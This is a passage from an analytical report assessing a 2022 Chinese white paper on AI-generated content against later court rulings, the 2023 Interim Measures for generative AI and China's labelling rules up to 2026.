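Prompts have also led to a lawsuit. In August 2022, a month before the white paper came out, a company typed several sets of them into an image generator, asking for features such as "Art Nouveau style", according to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*. Li and colleagues report that in November 2025 a Shanghai court treated unstructured, list-like prompts as mere ideas, which copyright doesn't cover. By contrast, a Guangzhou court gave two people suspended prison sentences for recording and reselling more than 1,700 audiovisual works. An article on Mondaq explains that the court rejected the defence that AI had made the dramas automatically, because their makers had supplied original scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts.

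None of these rulings binds other courts in the way an English or American precedent would. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Copyright* warns that the Beijing cases may carry limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court adopts them as model cases. On 7 September 2026, that court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes but left open whether AI output is a work. 安 (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, quotes the officials' commentary that scholars and judges are far from agreeing on this. The institutes overstated the conflict between the two early rulings, but they were right that the law needed clarifying, as it still does.

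Courts have since ruled on who is liable when AI output infringes someone else's rights, which chapter four doesn't cover. The first judgment came from the Guangzhou Internet Court on 8 February 2024. Users of an AI service could get pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, just by typing the character's name, and the court held the company that ran the service liable. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, discuss this case alongside later judgments from Zhejiang and Shanghai, which bear on whether AI companies can use the "safe harbour" that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post.

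The 2026 guidance makes liability depend on control. A company can't avoid liability just because a machine made the picture. Judges should consider what each party did, who supplied the training data, what precautions the company took and who profited. The copyright owner must first show that the AI produced the content and that it closely resembles the protected work. A developer that denies infringement then has to give evidence about its training data and how the model works, because nobody else has access to that information. Users can also be liable if they knew or should have known of the protected work.

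### The argument about misinformation

The institutes argue that AI-generated content increases the risk of misinformation for several reasons. Deep learning makes output so realistic that people can't tell it from the real thing, and the tools are becoming easy enough for anyone to swap faces, alter voices or join an "internet troll army". Because people tend to believe what they see, a fake can reach them instantly and convince them. The authorities struggle to trace the people who make fakes, who are numerous, scattered, mobile and hidden behind online identities. The rules are also vague and out of date, so it is hard to say which borderline fakes are illegal.

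This passage contains no incidents or measurements. Its first step also fits badly with an earlier page of the same chapter, where the institutes complain that synthetic speech sounds mechanical and that image processing gives disappointing results. Both could be true, since a faker may need only one good clip while a company needs reliable quality, but the institutes don't make that distinction.

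The argument about realism and cost has held up well. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) states that a few photographs or a short voice recording can be enough to make a convincing copy of a person. China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) describes AI impersonation as cheap, fast-spreading and hard to undo. Both are state media reports explaining why new rules were necessary, and they offer no measurements either. But real victims had gone to court by then. In April 2024, for instance, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in China's first case over a cloned voice.

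The white paper's argument about trust is too simple. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child under rubble spread widely on Chinese social media, even though one of the child's hands had six fingers. People shared it because it was moving and seemed to fit the news, so a fake can succeed without being very realistic. Trust can also fall as people learn about fakes, and they may then dismiss genuine footage, a harm that the institutes don't consider.

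The same picture is evidence against the claim that fakers are hard to trace. Within days, Chinese police found a man who had linked it to the earthquake, partly because Chinese platforms must register users' real identities. But one famous post is easier to investigate than thousands of small accounts, and the Supreme People's Court didn't assume that victims could always find the culprit in time. Under its guidance, a person facing harm that would be hard to repair can ask for an injunction, and the judge may direct it at the platform or the AI company as well as the user.

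Since January 2021, China's Civil Code had prohibited people from using information technology to forge someone's likeness in violation of their rights, and it gave voices similar protection. Judges could therefore act against plain cases of impersonation, but they wanted more detailed rules for harder ones. Zhang (2026) reports in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* that the growing number of cases had led to demands for a fuller legal framework, and that the State Council, China's cabinet, was working on comprehensive legislation.

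The institutes feared that the public would lose its judgment in a contest of ideas, which suggests political or social manipulation, but this conclusion remains unproven. The harms in the court's guidance are mostly private, such as fake celebrities selling goods, invented sexual rumours and damaged reputations. That may be because civil courts hear from people who have lost money or standing and seldom see campaigns to change opinion. Even so, the best evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a narrower claim about fraud and impersonation.

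### Face-swapping as a product and a danger

In chapter three, CAICT and JD Explore Academy praise the face-swapping apps FaceApp, ZAO and Avatarify for going viral and topping Apple's download chart, and they recommend the technique to film producers who need to replace a disgraced actor. In chapter four, they describe the ease with which anyone can swap a face as a threat to public judgment. They never say what separates the good uses of face-swapping from the bad ones.

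ZAO was a good example of the problem of consent. The app, which put users' faces into film clips, appeared at the end of August 2019. Its terms gave the company sweeping, permanent rights over what users uploaded, which caused an immediate outcry. On 3 September the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned representatives of Momo, the company behind ZAO, over the irregular privacy agreement and the risk of data leaks. It told them to correct the terms, collect personal information lawfully and protect it better. The ministry oversees CAICT, yet the white paper, published three years later, mentions only the app's popularity. Momo was also a listed company, not the sort of small newcomer blamed in chapter four.

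The 2026 guidance specifies when imitating a person infringes their rights, which the white paper does not. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) explains that making and using a recognisable digital likeness of someone without their consent infringes their rights, as does training a program on a person's voice without consent in order to imitate it. The guidance also protects the interests of the dead, which is relevant to the "digital resurrection" of actors, another use that the institutes admire.

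### Risks that are missing

The White Paper on AI-Generated Content doesn't mention the risk that a program might give a fluent, confident answer that is wrong. The omission is understandable in a survey of template-based newsroom software, but GPT-3's public output had included made-up facts since 2020. By 2026 such "hallucinations" were common enough for the Supreme People's Court to address them. According to the court, a company becomes liable when its system generates something that violates a person's rights and the company fails to act promptly once notified.

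The White Paper also barely covers consent for training data. Chapter five only calls for balanced protection of AI works and "the data on which they depend". Consent has since become one of the hardest questions in the field, and the Supreme People's Court did not settle it either. 安 describes the two positions. Supporters of training without permission compare it to human learning, argue that it seldom reproduces a work or interferes with the work's normal use, and cite the cost of finding millions of scattered owners. Opponents reply that models sometimes do reproduce works or compete with them, that commercial and non-commercial training should be treated differently, and that the exceptions in current law do not cover training without permission.

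The White Paper does not discuss AI helping people make weapons, although the institutes look forward to AI that finds new drugs. In March 2022 researchers at an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, had reported that their drug-design program proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours once they rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Making a working weapon takes far more than a list of molecules, but the ability to design drugs clearly had a dangerous use as well.

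The institutes also do not discuss the loss of human control, and in their forecasts they treat independence as a goal. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Xi Jinping called for timely improvements to the measures that guard against AI getting out of control.

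## The governance proposals compared with the 2023 Interim Measures

Chapter five of the white paper contains about five pages of advice on the problems raised in chapter four. CAICT and JD Explore Academy address government, industry, companies and the public in turn, with separate advice for each on promoting AI-generated content and on controlling its risks. Ten months later, seven Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which made some of the same ideas binding, changed others and left several out.

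### The advice to government, industry, companies and the public

The institutes want ministries to promote AIGC through plans, subsidies, pilot projects and open contests in which research teams bid to solve a published problem. They also want the state to pool data, coordinate computing power, support open-source algorithms, and extend AIGC beyond media and shops to factories, city planning, scientific research and help for disadvantaged groups. They do not estimate the cost of these projects or rank them.

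The White Paper's advice on risk is more specific. It lists five existing or draft rules that already set legal limits, but treats liability and intellectual property as unsettled. It recommends that lawmakers work out who is responsible among those who supply the technology, spread the content and use the tools. People who make deepfakes would have to disclose and label them, and the channels that carry them would be expected to get better at detecting them. The White Paper also calls for standards that separate imitation, plagiarism and fair use, and for guidelines that sort AIGC into classes and grades, out of concern that people will lose themselves in a flood of content. But the wording is tentative, and the verb "explore" (探索) appears six times in this block of advice.

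The White Paper asks industry to jointly develop and open-source very large models, build shared training and test data, and help write international rules, partly so that Chinese firms can win more business abroad. To manage risk, it proposes that leading companies, research institutes and standards bodies draw up codes of conduct, settle disputes, keep industry blacklists and coordinate in a crisis. This would give large companies such as JD a leading part in setting the standards for their smaller competitors.

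The White Paper on AI-Generated Content recommends that companies turn research into products faster and expand into related businesses, including content moderation. It also recommends building libraries of content templates, although it criticises such templates in chapter four. It says companies should give ethics and safety the same weight as growth and voluntarily label generated content. Large platforms should also improve detection, let users flag bad content, correct rumours quickly and publish transparency reports on their moderation.

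For the public, the White Paper proposes promotion through publicity, modelled on a state television gala of May 2022 that brought more than a million young people into a virtual music world run by Tencent Music. It also proposes protecting people through "digital literacy", with free verification tools and telephone advice lines to help them check what they see online. It offers no evidence that any of these methods work.

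### Where the texts agree and differ

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023 and the final text on 13 July. Several of the final text's closest matches with the white paper are missing from the draft.

| Subject | White paper, September 2022 | Draft Measures, April 2023 | Final Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of regulation | "Inclusive and prudent", with classes and grades | Neither phrase | Both phrases (Articles 3 and 16) |
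| Computing power and data | Coordinate computing, pool data, open-source algorithms | General support for basic technology | Shared computing and public training data (Article 6) |
| International rules | Help write them and win markets | International cooperation | Help write them, on equal terms (Article 6) |
| Labelling | Makers disclose; companies label voluntarily | Compulsory, under the Deep Synthesis Provisions | Same duty (Article 12) |
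| Responsibility | Divide it among suppliers, distributors and users | Provider answers as the content's producer | Same principle (Article 9) |
| Excessive use | Guidelines for content that absorbs people | Provider protects all users | Provider protects minors (Article 10) |
| Intellectual property | Standards for ownership and fair use | Do not infringe | Do not infringe (Articles 4 and 7) |
| Training data | Balanced protection for the data behind AI works | Provider guarantees truth and accuracy | Provider takes effective steps to improve them (Article 7) |
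| Security assessment and algorithm filing | No proposal | All services offered to the public | Services able to sway or mobilise the public (Article 17) |

The white paper and Article 3 of the Interim Measures describe regulatory style in almost the same words. Both use 包容审慎 ("inclusive and prudent"), and the white paper's 分级分类 ("by grade and class") appears in Article 3 as 分类分级 ("by class and grade"). English readers may miss the match because the translation in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), uses "tolerant and cautious" for 包容审慎.

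The passages on promotion have similar aims but differ in detail. Article 6 of the Measures encourages home-grown chips, which the white paper's recommendations don't mention. The United States tightened controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month after the white paper came out, which may explain the addition. The Measures, however, don't mention subsidies or open-source models.

The most important difference is who is responsible. CAICT and JD Explore Academy wanted to divide responsibility among everyone involved, whereas Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content. A provider is anyone who offers the public a generative AI service, including through a programming interface. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes this as the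 first time Chinese regulations had treated AI providers as content producers. Earlier rules had separated the people who make content from the services that carry it, and a service was liable only if it knew or should have known of an infringement.

Under the Measures, a provider has both sets of duties. Article 14 requires it to stop and remove illegal output, correct the model, report to the authorities and act against users who break the law. Critics think this is too much for one company. Zou and Zhang defend it because providers shape the output when they train and adjust their models. They also see a weakness in Article 4, which binds users as well as providers but attaches no direct liability to users, even when a user's instructions largely determine the result. The Measures also give users no way to appeal if a provider wrongly cuts them off.

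The April draft was closer to the white paper on excessive use than the final text was. The draft required providers to guard against overdependence in users of any age, while the final Article 10 covers only minors. CAC addressed overuse by users of any age again in December 2025, when it published draft rules for AI companions that would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

The White Paper called for standards on ownership and fair use. The Interim Measures require providers to respect intellectual property and to train on lawfully sourced data, but they do not specify who owns the output or when training on someone's work is lawful, so those questions went to the courts.

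Several of the heaviest duties in the Measures have no counterpart in the white paper. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans various kinds of output, including incitement to subversion or separatism. The white paper mentions illegal and harmful uses and the management of public opinion, but sets no political criteria for a model's output. Article 8 requires providers to write clear rules for data annotation (labeling training examples), train the annotators and check samples of their work.

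Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with CAC, including the type of algorithm, its uses and the provider's own assessment of it. The white paper cites the 2021 rules that created this filing system but doesn't propose extending it. In practice, filing became the main requirement for entering the market, and by the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered with CAC.

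The Measures omit the blacklists, hotlines and published transparency reports that the white paper proposes. Article 19 requires providers to tell inspectors, when asked, the source, size and type of their training data and how the algorithm works, so the government learns more about a model than its users do.

The two texts also differ in scope. The white paper covers content regardless of who makes it, while Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. A newsroom that uses its own program to write earthquake bulletins, or a studio that restores old films, probably falls outside the Measures. Much of chapter three of the white paper describes work of this kind.

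### Labelling from 2019 to 2026

Labelling is the easiest proposal to follow from one text to the next, and it predates the white paper. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Sheehan (2024) traces the duty to rules on online audio and video that CAC and two other agencies issued in November 2019. The rules required conspicuous labels on false recordings made with deep learning. They also required platforms to use technology that detects fakes and to correct rumours spread with them.

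On 28 January 2022, CAC published draft rules on "deep synthesis", the regulatory term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The draft already required a technical mark on all output and a conspicuous label on types that could easily mislead, such as imitated voices and swapped faces.

CAICT and JD Explore Academy cite this draft on the page before their own labelling proposal, which is weaker. They suggest that government "explore" a duty for makers of deepfakes and that companies label content voluntarily, although CAC had proposed a compulsory duty eight months earlier. They may have wanted to avoid presuming that the draft would become law, or they may have preferred a lighter rule. Either way, the white paper can't be the source of compulsory labelling.

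The final Deep Synthesis Provisions, which CAC and two ministries signed on 25 November 2022, kept the two kinds of label. Article 16 requires a technical label that doesn't interfere with use. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label on listed types of content, including chatbot text, that might confuse or mislead the public. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove or hide either label. The Provisions took effect on 10 January 2023.

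Article 12 of the Interim Measures added very little to the existing labelling rules. It requires providers to label images, video and other content according to the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and its wording is nearly the same as that of Article 16 of the April draft. It doesn't define when content might mislead, a gap that Zou and Zhang say could affect everyday uses of the technology.

A technical guide of August 2023 added detail by distinguishing explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which software reads from the file. CAC published draft labelling rules and a draft national standard in September 2024, and the final versions took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must now put implicit labels in a file's metadata (the descriptive information stored with it) and explicit labels on the kinds of content listed in Article 17. The standard, GB 45438-2025,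 specifies the form of both.

The 2025 rules also require platforms to check what users upload:

- If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers that it is.
- If the metadata contains no such label but the user declares the content AI-generated, the platform must say that it may be.
- If there is neither a metadata label nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it must mark the content as suspected AI output.

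This is close to the white paper's proposal for better detection by the channels that carry fakes, but the 2019 rules already included a similar requirement. The checks are limited because a screenshot does not preserve the original metadata, and detection software both misses generated content and flags genuine content. Users can also obtain a file without an explicit label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, in which case the provider must keep a record for at least six months. Honest users and ordinary commercial content are therefore easier to cover than people determined to deceive.

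In 2026 these labelling duties apply alongside the Interim Measures, which remain interim while the State Council works on broader legislation. Article 21 of the Measures relies on other laws for most of its sanctions, including the Cybersecurity Law, whose maximum fines rose in January 2026.

### The question of influence

Most of the wording shared by the white paper and the Interim Measures is older than the white paper, so the resemblances do not show that it was a blueprint for the Measures, although CAICT's parent ministry co-signed them. Both texts use the phrase "inclusive and prudent", which Premier Li Keqiang used in his 2017 government work report, when the new industries in question included bicycle sharing. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the white paper cites, had already called for regulation by grade and class.

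The April draft is stronger evidence against the idea of a blueprint. If CAC had worked from the white paper, its first version should have resembled it most, but the draft was much stricter. According to Han Kun's comparison of the two texts, it covered research and development as well as public services, required users to give their real identities, and gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. It also set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Output had to be "true and accurate", a standard that no language model could meet. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called the similar requirement for training data potentially impossible to meet.

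CAC removed or softened all of these provisions by July, and added the phrase "inclusive and prudent" and most of the promotional clauses. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, found the final text far more supportive of the industry than they had expected. The law firm Zhong Lun also saw more restrained duties and a clear wish to encourage AI.

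*Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023) attributes the substantial revisions between the draft and final Measures to public comments. CAC approved the Measures at a meeting on 23 May, less than two weeks after the comment period closed on 10 May. CAICT may have commented on the draft, or the industry ministry could have passed on CAICT's views. Either would explain why language like the white paper's appeared only in the final version, but so would complaints from any large technology company.

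CAC gave its reasons in an official Q&A. It cited an instruction from a Politburo meeting chaired by Xi Jinping to value general-purpose AI, foster innovation and guard against risk. It also cited the need to carry out existing laws and the problems that had come with the technology's rapid growth, including false information, misuse of personal data, poor data security and bias. It mentioned neither CAICT nor the white paper. The Politburo met on 28 April 2023, 17 days after CAC published the draft, so its instruction is a better explanation for the friendlier final text than a white paper from the previous September.

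The new rules were a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five days after CAC and the ministries signed the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Those Provisions already covered generated text, but Sheehan reports that CAC officials considered them insufficient. The officials had written them with deepfakes in mind, and the labels they required did little to address the new concerns about text from general-purpose models. The Provisions also applied only to internet services. The white paper did not predict a general assistant like ChatGPT and offered little on these points.

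The evidence for CAICT's influence as an institution is much better. Sheehan writes that in early 2019 CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body that CAICT leads in practice, to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. CAICT ran the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee studied recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and from January 2020 collected examples of software that made or detected fakes. CAICT was therefore helping CAC with deepfakes three years before the white paper and two years before the deep synthesis draft.

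That record shows access but doesn't show who wrote any clause. CAC drafts regulations mostly in private and may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation, some of whom write parts of it. The published rules don't show who wrote each part. Sheehan thinks that CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the April text and that its internet law bureau had drafted the deep synthesis rules. Work on one set of rules therefore doesn't show involvement in the other.

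Party documents used "deepfake" (深度伪造) until Tencent promoted the milder "deep synthesis" (深度合成), which CAC then put in the title of its deep synthesis rules. The white paper had no such visible effect on the wording of the Interim Measures, which use neither "AIGC" nor the three levels of twinning, editing and creation. The Measures instead use "generative artificial intelligence" (生成式人工智能), a term that appears in the white paper only in one of the Gartner forecasts, where the institutes describe it as one of AIGC's tools.

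Proving influence would require more direct evidence, such as a list of the drafters, a submission from CAICT on the April draft, or an account by someone who took part. Without it, the institutes and CAC more likely drew on the same earlier rules and official phrases, some of which CAICT had helped to develop.
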